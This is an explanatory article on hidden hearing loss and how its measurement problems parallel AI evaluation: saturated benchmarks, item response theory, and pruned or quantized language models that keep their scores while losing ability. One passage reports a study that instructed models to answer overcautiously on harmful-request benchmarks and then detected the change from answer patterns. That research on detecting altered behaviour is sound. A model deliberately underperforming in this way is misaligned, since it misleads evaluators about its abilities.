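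The speech test, QuickSIN, consists of lists of six sentences spoken over four other voices. The first sentence is 25 dB louder than the voices, and the last is equally loud. Each sentence has five key words, and the standard score is 25.5 minus the number of key words the listener gets right. The two age groups' scores did not differ significantly. When the researchers looked at each noise level separately, the middle-aged group did worse only on the last and hardest sentence. Missing one more word there changes the score by only 1 dB, so adding up all six sentences can hide a difference that appears in only one.

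The researchers also filmed the listeners' pupils, which widen with mental effort. When the sentence was 10 dB louder than the competing voices, both groups got nearly every word right, but the middle-aged listeners' pupils widened more steeply in the seconds after the sentence ended. This group seems to have worked harder for the same score. Listeners whose pupils widened more at this easy level also tended to do worse at the hardest one.

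eLife, which published the study, judged the evidence linking synapse loss to hearing difficulties "compelling". In a commentary in the same journal, Ponsot (2024), in *Unravelling hidden hearing loss*, is more careful, noting that the study does not establish causation. The middle-aged group also had worse hearing above 8 kHz, and small differences in ordinary thresholds, all within the normal range, helped to predict who did badly in noise.

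### How much nerve loss a word test misses

Many clinics already use one suprathreshold test, in which patients repeat single words in a quiet room. Stéphane Maison describes in *Canadian Audiologist* (2022) how he and his colleagues used old records of this test from nearly 48,000 patients, or about 96,000 ears. They used each ear's audiogram to calculate how much of the speech the patient could hear and what word score to expect. A lower score than expected suggests that the ear or brain processed the sound badly even though it was loud enough.

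Patients with faults in the outer or middle ear, which only make sounds quieter, scored about as well as expected. The largest shortfalls were in patients with conditions known or suspected to destroy nerve fibres, such as tumours on the nearby balance nerve and Ménière's disease, which causes attacks of vertigo and hearing loss. One 83-year-old patient with Ménière's disease, whose ear was examined after death, had only about 8% of the original nerve connections left on the affected side. This patient had scored 34% on the word test, compared with the 99% predicted from the audiogram.

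To estimate how much nerve loss the test misses, the researchers matched average word scores at each age with average nerve loss at that age in preserved ears from other people. They concluded that a person must lose more than 60% of the nerve before word scores in quiet fall below 90%. At age 60, when people have lost an average of 46%, the loss lowers scores by less than 5%. These figures are rough because they combine different groups of people, and damaged hair cells probably account for part of the decline in scores. But they suggest that loud, clear speech is almost as poor a test of the nerve as faint tones. Maison expects tests that use noisy or sped-up speech to be more sensitive.

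### Studies that found no effect

The largest studies of noise-exposed young adults with normal audiograms have mostly found no effect of the exposure. Prendergast, Guest and colleagues measured wave I in 126 people aged 18 to 36, some of whom had worked in the music industry for years. People with more lifetime noise exposure did not have a smaller wave I. Men with more exposure had weaker responses to a tone that varied rapidly in loudness, but the link was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age.

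Prendergast and colleagues, at the same Manchester laboratory, gave a largely overlapping group of 138 people a long series of listening tasks. These included detecting small differences in pitch and loudness, locating sounds, understanding speech against noise and judging musical chords. They found only weak links between performance and noise exposure, many in the opposite direction to what they expected. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

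Most of these volunteers had no particular trouble hearing, so they may have been the wrong people to study. Guest and colleagues, also in Manchester, therefore recruited people who said they struggled to understand speech in noise. After screening, they tested the remaining 32 with the colours and numbers described above. Only 16 had a confirmed difficulty, meaning that they scored no better than about the worst tenth of people without complaints. The researchers compared these 16 with 16 others of the same sex and similar age, whose thresholds were similar up to 14 kHz.

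The typical listener in the first group had substantial difficulty, needing the target voice to be 5.5 dB louder, relative to the other voices, than the typical listener in the second did. Yet the two groups had similar brainstem responses, envelope-following responses and histories of noise exposure. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that synapse loss usually causes such complaints. Guest and colleagues also cite a larger study in which 110 patients with this problem reported no more noise exposure than 70 people without it.

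Other laboratories have had similar results. Guest and colleagues describe a study that compared 31 young people who had been to a median of 90 loud music events in two years with 30 who had been to a median of four. The groups did not differ significantly in wave I, the envelope-following response or any listening task. The ratio of wave I to wave V did differ, but the difference would not have been significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

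### Why the results conflict

Poor records of noise exposure could explain some of the null results. The Manchester researchers interviewed each volunteer about every loud activity in their life and entered the answers into this formula:

U = 10^((L − A − 90)/10) × Y × W × D × H / 2080

L is the noise level in dB(A), and A is the reduction from any hearing protection. Y is the number of years, W the weeks per year, D the days per week and H the hours per day. One unit equals a year of full-time work at 90 dB(A). Suppose someone has spent four hours a week in nightclubs, 50 weeks a year for five years, without earplugs. The researchers assumed that all nightclubs are at 105 dB(A), which gives an exposure of about 15 units. If the clubs this person went to were actually at 95 dB(A), the exposure was about 1.5 units, the same as six months of clubbing at 105 dB(A).

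Maison considers such noise histories unreliable because people forget. Some construction workers also told his team that they protected their hearing by playing music to cover the noise of their jackhammers. But unreliable histories cannot explain why Guest and colleagues found normal electrical responses in people with confirmed hearing difficulties, because they chose those people by their hearing rather than their noise histories.

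Another possibility is that the tests are too crude. If differences in head size and electrode contact change wave I more than synapse loss does, even a large study may not find the effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reflex separated their groups less clearly with standard clinical equipment than with their laboratory version. *Supra-threshold auditory brainstem response amplitudes in humans* (2018) found no link between noise exposure and wave I in young women with similar ages and audiograms, but acknowledges that a response to clicks may be too crude to show subtle damage. However, a theory is hard to disprove if every null result can be attributed to an insensitive test.

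The positive results also have weaknesses. *Auditory Electrophysiological and Perceptual Measures in Student Musicians with High Sound Exposure* (2023) shows that studies that found a link with noise relied on different measures. Two found a smaller wave I, another found a lower ratio of wave I to wave V, and Liberman and colleagues found a higher ratio of the summating potential to the action potential. When researchers can choose among several measures, one may differ between groups by chance. Hearing loss above 8 kHz is a more specific concern, because both noise and age cause it and it may directly affect electrical responses and speech scores. It cannot account for the weaker reflexes in Bharadwaj and colleagues' noise-exposed young adults, but it could contribute to many other findings.

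According to Ponsot, attention and memory are often better predictors of how well people understand complex speech in noise than the usual indicators of synaptopathy. Zink and colleagues checked that their two age groups had similar working memory, but no study can match people of different ages on everything that changes in the brain with age.

In *Auditory perception and neural representation of temporal features are altered by age*, Steenken, Beutelmann and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of age from those of synapse loss in gerbils. They used a drug to destroy synapses in young animals, then tested whether the animals could distinguish sounds that differed mainly in their fine timing. The treated animals had 19 synapses per inner hair cell in the relevant part of the cochlea, compared with 23 in untreated young animals, yet did just as well on the test. Old gerbils also had 19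 synapses per cell but did worse, so something other than synapse loss must have impaired them.

The experiment is only weak evidence against the synaptopathy theory. A fall from 23 synapses to 19 is a loss of 17%, and Oxenham's square-root formula predicts that this would make the smallest detectable difference only about 10% larger. The researchers tested eight treated gerbils, probably too few to reveal such a small change. Middle-aged people may have lost 40% or more of their synapses. Still, the result shows why comparing young and middle-aged people cannot, by itself, isolate the effect of lost synapses.

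### Diagnosis in 2025 and 2026

Shenoy and colleagues found 21 studies from 2019 onwards that compared people at high and low risk of synaptopathy, all with normal audiograms. The table shows how many reported a difference between the groups on each measure. The frequency-following response is a broader category that includes the envelope-following response.

| Measure | Studies reporting a difference |
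| --- | --- |
| Wave I amplitude | 8 of 12 |
| Electrocochleography | 4 of 6 |
| Middle-ear muscle reflex | 3 of 4 |
| Frequency-following response | 1 of 2 |

If wave I were unrelated to noise or age, chance alone would produce a significant difference in fewer than one of the 12 studies on average. Eight found one, though researchers may be less likely to publish null results. The review also left out studies without separate risk groups and anything published before 2019. These criteria excluded the 2016 study by Liberman and colleagues and the main null results from Manchester.

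Even a reliable difference between groups would not be enough to diagnose an individual patient, because two groups can have different averages while most of their members overlap. Of the 21 studies, 16 defined risk by noise exposure, and only one chose people because they had trouble understanding speech in noise. Researchers could not calculate how often the test in any of these studies was right, because no one knew which volunteers had actually lost synapses. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that there are no agreed criteria for diagnosing hidden hearing loss and that the lack of standard methods is a key barrier. They suggest combining an electrical measure with a listening test.

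A European project called EarDiTech has come closer to a practical test. Allen (2026), in *The test that finds the hearing loss doctors cannot detect*, an article for the European Commission, describes a portable device that researchers at Ghent University developed between 2022 and 2026. They used computer models of the inner ear to design a sound that makes as many synapses as possible respond at once. Electrodes on the forehead and earlobes record the response, and the researchers estimate the damage by comparing the size of the response with responses from people with normal hearing.

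According to Allen, clinical trials at Ghent have shown that the device can identify synaptopathy in different age groups. This presumably means its results agree with other indirect signs. The device still needs the CE marking that European law requires for medical equipment. Sarah Verhulst, who led the project, expects getting it to take 18 months to two years once the team has found investors. There is no approved treatment yet, but the researchers have also written software for hearing aids that adjusts sound to a patient's estimated synapse loss, and they report measurable benefits in trials.

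*Broadband Noise Acoustic Stapedial Reflex Thresholds*, a study from July 2026, still describes the condition as having no physiological or behavioural diagnostic markers in humans. An audiologist can use a speech test to confirm that someone like Samantha Bassett has trouble hearing in noise, but cannot tell her whether missing synapses are the reason. Maison, who believes that nerve damage is important, regards it as indisputable that many people with normal audiograms have difficulty hearing and that human ears lose nerve fibres. He considers it an open question whether the fibre loss causes the difficulty.

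## How the comparison maps onto AI, and why scores near 100% say little

Hearing researchers at least agree that synapses are worth counting, but nobody has identified a part of a language model whose loss would explain similar problems. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how well the tests match, and some match better than others.

| In hearing | In AI | Match | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
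| Faint tone in a quiet booth | Single clean question | Loose | Neither involves distractions, but only the hearing tester adjusts the difficulty until the person fails |
| Clear words in a quiet room | Saturated benchmark | Close | Many test-takers score near the ceiling |
| Speech in noise | Familiar task under load | Close | The material is easy and the conditions are hard |
| Synapse count | Measurement of internal activations | Loose | Researchers can record every activation but do not know which changes amount to damage |
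| Patient's complaint | User's report | Loose | A patient notices a change in their own hearing, while a user sees only some of a model's answers |
| Norm for healthy young ears | None | Missing | Models have no natural healthy state |

A clean question states its task fully and contains no irrelevant text. Load means extra demands added to a task the model can already do, such as having to find the question deep in a long document.

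Speech-in-noise tests and tasks under load have similar designs, but they work differently. Hearing researchers had a specific reason to expect that noise would expose the loss of low-rate nerve fibres. AI researchers have no equally specific theory of which load should expose which fault in a model, so they have to find out by experiment.

User reports are also weaker evidence than patients' complaints. Samantha Bassett, the air traffic controller, could say that her hearing changed on a particular day. A user who finds a model less helpful than last month may be right, but may also have started asking harder questions.

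### Threshold tests in AI

The closest thing in AI to an audiogram is a test that finds the hardest task a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has developed one for software tasks, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes. The researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

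P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time people typically needed, β is the slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and it plays the same role as the threshold α in the psychometric function.

Human working time is a less regular scale than decibels. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

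A threshold test can also run out of hard enough tasks. The current version of METR's time-horizon test has more tasks than the original, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026, leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. An audiologist would have the same difficulty if nearly every patient could hear the quietest tone the equipment produced. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

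Benchmarks made of very difficult questions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, resemble threshold tests because their questions lie near the limit of what models can do. A suprathreshold test for AI instead uses tasks that the model can do in easy conditions and makes the conditions more demanding. For a model that can multiply two-digit numbers, a threshold test would use longer and longer numbers, while a suprathreshold test would keep the two-digit numbers but scatter them through a long document or ask for several hundred products in a row. Testers can still increase these demands until the model fails, as Parthasarathy and colleagues did with competing voices.

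A saturated benchmark is uninformative for a different reason from the audiogram. The audiogram measures detection well, whereas a saturated benchmark is a poor measure of even the ability it is meant to test, because the leading models answer nearly all its questions correctly.

Audiologists have the same problem when they test speech in quiet. *Listening-Based Communication Ability in Adults With Hearing Loss* cites a study in which 28% of people with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the auditory nerve electrically, scored 100% on such a test. But Stronks, van Deurzen and colleagues (2025) write in *Effect of Speech Material and Scoring Method on Psychometric Curves* that implant users who understand speech very well in quiet often do far worse in noise.

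### How much a question reveals near the ceiling

Item response theory, the source of the item response curve, shows how quickly questions become uninformative as a test-taker finds them easier. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They used a version of the curve with no guessing rate:

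P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that the model gets the question right, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets the slope. The information that one answer provides about θ is:

I = a² · P(1 − P)

The formula is a squared ratio of signal to random variation. The slope of the curve, aP(1 − P), is the rate at which P changes with ability. An answer scored as 0 or 1 has a variance of P(1 − P), and dividing the squared slope by this variance gives the formula. It has the same form as the square of Oxenham's d′ for a nerve fibre, and it adds up over questions as d′ squared adds up over fibres.

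The table compares questions that have the same discrimination.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information, relative to a 50% question | Questions needed to match 100 questions at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.078 | 1,276 |
| 99% | 0.040 | 2,525 |

A question that a model answers correctly 98% of the time carries about one thirteenth as much information as one it answers correctly half the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that higher discrimination can make up for this, since doubling the discrimination parameter *a* quadruples the information. But at 98%, *a* would have to be about 3.6 times as large to make up for it completely.

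The formula also explains why audiologists keep lowering and raising the tone. This keeps most of the test near the level at which the person responds half the time, where each response is most informative. Adaptive tests for language models work similarly. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows for a common benchmark. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question left. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten such questions to estimate a model's score on several of their benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%. But the software can choose only from existing questions, and a saturated benchmark has few that are hard enough for the leading models.

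*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of benchmark questions were estimated to provide almost no information about the strongest and weakest models. This was partly because the usual calculation treats each question's difficulty as known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty about difficulty largely avoided the problem, so some questions that look useless may still provide a little information.

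### Comparing 98% with 96%

Suppose a model gets 98% of 500 questions right, and a compressed version of it gets 96%. The number of errors has doubled, from 10 to 20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n questions, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The standard error is 0.63 percentage points for the original and 0.88 for the compressed version. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.08 points. The 2-point difference is therefore about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 researchers usually require to call a result statistically significant.

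The same loss would be obvious on harder questions. In the model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a drop in ability that lowers the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 96% on an easy question would lower it from 50% to 33% on a harder one with the same discrimination. With 500 of the harder questions, the difference would be 5.6 standard errors.

Better statistics can help even with the easy questions. The calculation above treats the two scores as coming from separate tests, but Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The difference is 3.2 standard errors if the compressed version misses the 10 questions that the original missed and 10 more, but only 1.8 if the two versions have no errors in common.

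Asking each question several times also helps, because models often give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, comparing overall scores can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Averaging the results of repeated answers and comparing models question by question can detect differences as small as 2 to 4 points. But no statistical method can reveal the loss of an ability that the benchmark doesn't test.

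### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks that they found through developers' reports, highly cited papers and targeted searches. For each benchmark they compared the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

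The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculated standard errors. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so MATH-500 counted as having about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they would class as low saturation. Only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same class when the full number of questions is used, although their ranking changes little. The practical conclusion about MATH-500 still holds, because the gap between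 first and fifth place is only 1.4 standard errors even with all 500 questions.

The index also depends only on how close together the top scores are, not on whether they are near 100%. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the leading models have similar scores but may still have room to improve. Fewer than 29 benchmarks therefore have leading models near the ceiling.

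Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those released in the past two years. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, but there were only four, too few to show much.

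Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including, in some cases, wrong answers in the answer key. Even a perfect model might not score 100% on a benchmark with such errors. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because leading models may all score near the ceiling because they have mastered the task.

### Similar scores and different answers

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' individual answers on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and the version of GPQA they used has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of the GPQA questions. For models with accuracy above 60%, the range on MMLU-Pro was 16% to 38%.

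These models scored far below 100%. Two models that each get 98% of questions right must agree on at least 96% of them, because each can be wrong on only 2%. Yang and Wang also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and such pairs are common only when models make many mistakes. Their results show that models with equal scores can behave quite differently, but on a saturated benchmark nearly all of that difference would have to appear on other tasks.

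Yang and Wang argue that the disagreements are systematic, because the researchers fixed the prompts and removed random variation from the answers. But Miller warns that removing randomness can turn a slight preference into a certainty. If one model gives option A a 51% probability and option B 49%, and another gives the reverse, the two will disagree every time, even though their probabilities are almost the same.

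Disagreements can still have serious consequences. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which three imaginary AI systems read patients' records for a side effect. One made random errors and was 85% accurate. The other two were about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and the other in patients who did not. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale. The less accurate system led to an estimate of 0.62, which was closer than the estimates from the other two, 0.37 and 1.43 respectively.

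The researchers then had eight real models score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people scored them.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar disagreements on safety benchmarks. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were so similar in ability that a 40-question test could not separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in each pair still differed on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are probably noise, since a model does not always give the same answer to the same question.

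### When a difference means that a model got worse

A benchmark that cannot rank the leading models has too few questions or too few hard ones, and the models may be equally good or very different. Yang and Wang's results are stronger evidence of a difference, because two models that consistently answer differently must process some questions differently. But neither has necessarily lost any ability, and models can also differ internally while giving identical answers. To show that a model has got worse, researchers need a reference model, usually an earlier version, and a definition of what counts as worse.

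Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed how much an earlier result can help. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on all or only some of the questions in a benchmark of harmful requests. They first looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, which requires no earlier result from the same model. This caught at least 90% of the cases in which only some answers had changed, but only 35% of those in which the instruction applied to every question. A model that changes uniformly can look like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. When they compared each model's ability with an earlier estimate, they caught 84% of the uniform changes.

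Even when an earlier version of a model is available for comparison, chance variation can look like a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two versions on the same questions. The method also compares two sets of answers from a single unchanged model to show how much difference chance produces. Compressed models are a convenient place to start looking for hidden degradation because the original is usually still available.

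## Pruned and compressed models that keep their benchmark scores

Kujawa and Liberman knew that noise had destroyed their mice's synapses because they had exposed the animals themselves and could compare them with unexposed mice. AI researchers can run a similar experiment by compressing a working model, which deliberately removes or coarsens part of it. Their experiment is better in some ways, because they can test the same model before and after the damage, know exactly what they changed, and start again with a fresh copy.

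### Rounding weights and removing layers

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization has to round the weights, which changes nearly all of them slightly but removes none. For a small model with 8 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed from about 16 gigabytes to 4.

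Pruning removes weights altogether. Some methods set individual weights to zero throughout the model, while layer pruning deletes whole layers and joins up the ones on either side. This sounds drastic, but each layer only adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the list that enters layer ℓ, and f is the correction. If the correction is small, removing it barely changes the next layer's input.

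Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, chose which layers to delete by measuring the angle between the list entering a block of layers and the list leaving it. They removed the block with the smallest angle, then fine-tuned the model, training it briefly on more text to repair the damage. The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper layers, which are nearer the model's output.

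The pruned models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge and problem solving, barely changed until 45 to 55% of the layers had been removed from Llama 2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from Qwen models. Accuracy then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A ceiling effect can't explain the initial stability, because the largest Llama 2 model started at only about 69%.

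Other measurements showed damage much earlier. With any amount of pruning, Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a test of common sense. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, like MMLU, so the format alone does not explain why MMLU scores held up. The models' errors in predicting the next token of ordinary text also grew steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

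Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Another possibility was that pruned models struggle whenever they have to write a lot before answering. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MMLU was again fairly stable under pruning when it had to write out its reasoning, which counts against the second explanation. This is not a strong test, because even the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way.

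### Long reasoning with one to three layers missing

Newer models often write thousands of tokens (typically words or parts of words) of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems if they can write more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) examined how pruning affects this ability in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, an older 28-layer Qwen model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions.

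The researchers pruned each model in three ways. ShortGPT deletes the layers that change their input least. Reverse-order pruning starts with the second-to-last layer and works backwards. LaCo merges neighbouring layers instead of deleting them. The researchers then tested the pruned models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME24 (30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition), with a reasoning budget of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Another language model marked the answers, so that an unusual format would not count as a mistake.

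Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy declined only gradually as ShortGPT removed layers. But removing one layer sharply reduced its AIME24 accuracy, and removing 10% of the layers, about four, brought it close to zero. Someone who checked only MMLU would have thought the model was nearly intact.

Removing one layer did less damage elsewhere. Qwen3-8B still improved with larger token budgets, and on GPQA Diamond the pruned model scored close to the original or slightly above it. With two or three layers removed, accuracy dropped steeply and extra tokens hardly helped. Averaged over the three pruning methods, the model with one layer removed solved 35% of AIME24 problems with 512 tokens and 45% with 8,192. With two layers removed, it solved 8% and 15%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 45% to 15% amounts to nine problems.

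The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Removing one layer clearly weakened the benefit of longer reasoning, and with two layers removed, generating more tokens sometimes made its answers worse. Wang and colleagues also removed its layers one at a time and found that nearly every one mattered for AIME24.

Repeated attempts did not make up for the loss either. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B and its pruned versions up to 32 attempts and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The pruned versions improved with more attempts, but those missing two or more layers stayed well below the original.

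### Loops and attempted repairs

Many of the pruned models' answers became repetitive. One AIME24 problem is to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some whole number n, and then the smallest n that works for that p. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found that p is 17, but then repeated the same statement about 17 dividing 83,521 − 17 until it reached its output limit. On other problems it reached a promising result but then kept rechecking cases it had already ruled out.

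Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times.

| Version | Looping responses, s1.1-7B | Looping responses, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 30% | 10% |
| ShortGPT, one layer | 83% | 40% |
| ShortGPT, two layers | 87% | 100% |
| Reverse-order, one layer | 97% | 53% |
| Reverse-order, two layers | 63% | 87% |
| LaCo, one layer | 77% | 3% |
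| LaCo, two layers | 100% | 10% |

Loops are probably not the whole explanation. LaCo did not make Qwen3-8B loop more than the original, but the version with one merged layer solved at most 27% of AIME24 problems, even after some fine-tuning. The corresponding ShortGPT and Reverse-order versions, which had looped far more before fine-tuning, reached 43% and 60%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that text quality and accuracy can also decline separately in other models. Removing certain layers from Qwen and Llama models ruined their mathematics while their text stayed fluent, and removing one layer from a Mistral model made it ramble after giving a valid answer, without lowering its scores.

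Directly discouraging repetition made performance worse. With 8,192 tokens and one layer removed, a strong penalty on repeated tokens cut Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy from 48% to 12%, perhaps because a correct calculation has to repeat numbers and symbols.

Fine-tuning stopped nearly all the loops but did not restore the lost ability. Wang and colleagues retrained all the weights on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions, and also tried LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Retraining all the weights on 10,000 solutions worked best, but the pruned models still fell further behind the original as the token budget grew. On the problem about primes, the fine-tuned s1.1-7B no longer got stuck, but it wrongly identified the prime as 11 and confidently gave 5 as the final answer instead of 110.

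The fine-tuned versions of s1.1-7B also looked more careful than they were. A language model counted how often they checked a result, went back to correct a step or divided the problem into parts when reasoning through AIME24. The rates of checking and correcting returned to about those of the original model, but the rate of dividing problems into parts did not fully recover.

There were some exceptions. With two layers removed in reverse order, one LoRA run brought Qwen3-8B to 57% on AIME24 and 93% on MATH-500. But Wang and colleagues had tried five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and chosen among them by scores on the test problems, which inflates the best run's result. The other four rates gave between 20% and 47% on AIME24. The researchers accept that retraining on a much larger scale might work.

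Both models are small, and Gromov and colleagues found that larger ones tolerated pruning better, so a leading model might have to lose more layers before it showed the same damage.

### Flips behind a stable score

Accuracy can also hide changes within a single benchmark. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced a count of flips, which are answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when a model is compressed. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only a scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips.

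The gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more easily than correct ones. This offsets the fact that a correct answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has to change to the single right one. Rounding errors are more likely to change an answer when the gap in probability between the model's top two options is small. Dutta and colleagues call this gap the top margin, and it tends to be small when the answer is wrong. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

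One 4-bit version of that model changed 5.0% of the answers the original got right and 13.2% of those it got wrong. Suppose the original answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The 4-bit version would lose 30 of those correct answers and change about 53 of the wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, with 30 correct answers lost and about 26 gained, although 56 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

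Flips are widespread in published results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, and found that the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Two 4-bit versions of one Qwen model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on GSM8K, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other was wrong.

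A flip may be only a small loss, because the original model may have been close to guessing. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization did the most harm on items that the original model had answered with low confidence. Few flips can occur on a saturated benchmark, because both models get nearly every item right.

Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which the model writes freely, to test whether flips matter to users. GPT-4 scored the original Llama-2-70B at 7.43 out of 10 and its compressed versions between 6.80 and 7.23. The researchers also read the responses. When asked to list only books published after 1980, a 4-bit version included some from 1954, and it did not follow an instruction to begin a story with a particular sentence. These were selected failures, and some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression,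 which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. The same noise may explain part of the declines. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning of changed behaviour that may or may not show up as worse performance.

### Predicting flips from output probabilities

A flip records only whether an answer crossed the line between right and wrong. Researchers can also compare all the probabilities behind the answers. KL divergence and total variation are two ways of doing this. For one position in a text, they are:

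KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

TV = ½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) is the original model's probability that the next token is v, q(v) is the compressed model's, and the sums run over all possible tokens. Both measures are zero if the two models give identical probabilities. The examples below have only three possible tokens.

| Original | Compressed | Total variation | KL divergence | Most likely token changes? |
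| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 44%, 46%, 10% | 0.06 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 95%, 3%, 2% | 89%, 9%, 2% | 0.06 | 0.029 | No |

In both rows, 6% of the probability has moved from one token to another. KL divergence is larger in the second row, even though the most likely token stays the same.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared total variation with flips over long texts, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The original and the copy read the same text, and a flip here meant that the most likely next token changed. The share of flipped tokens was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.06 therefore means that roughly 6% of next-token choices have changed.

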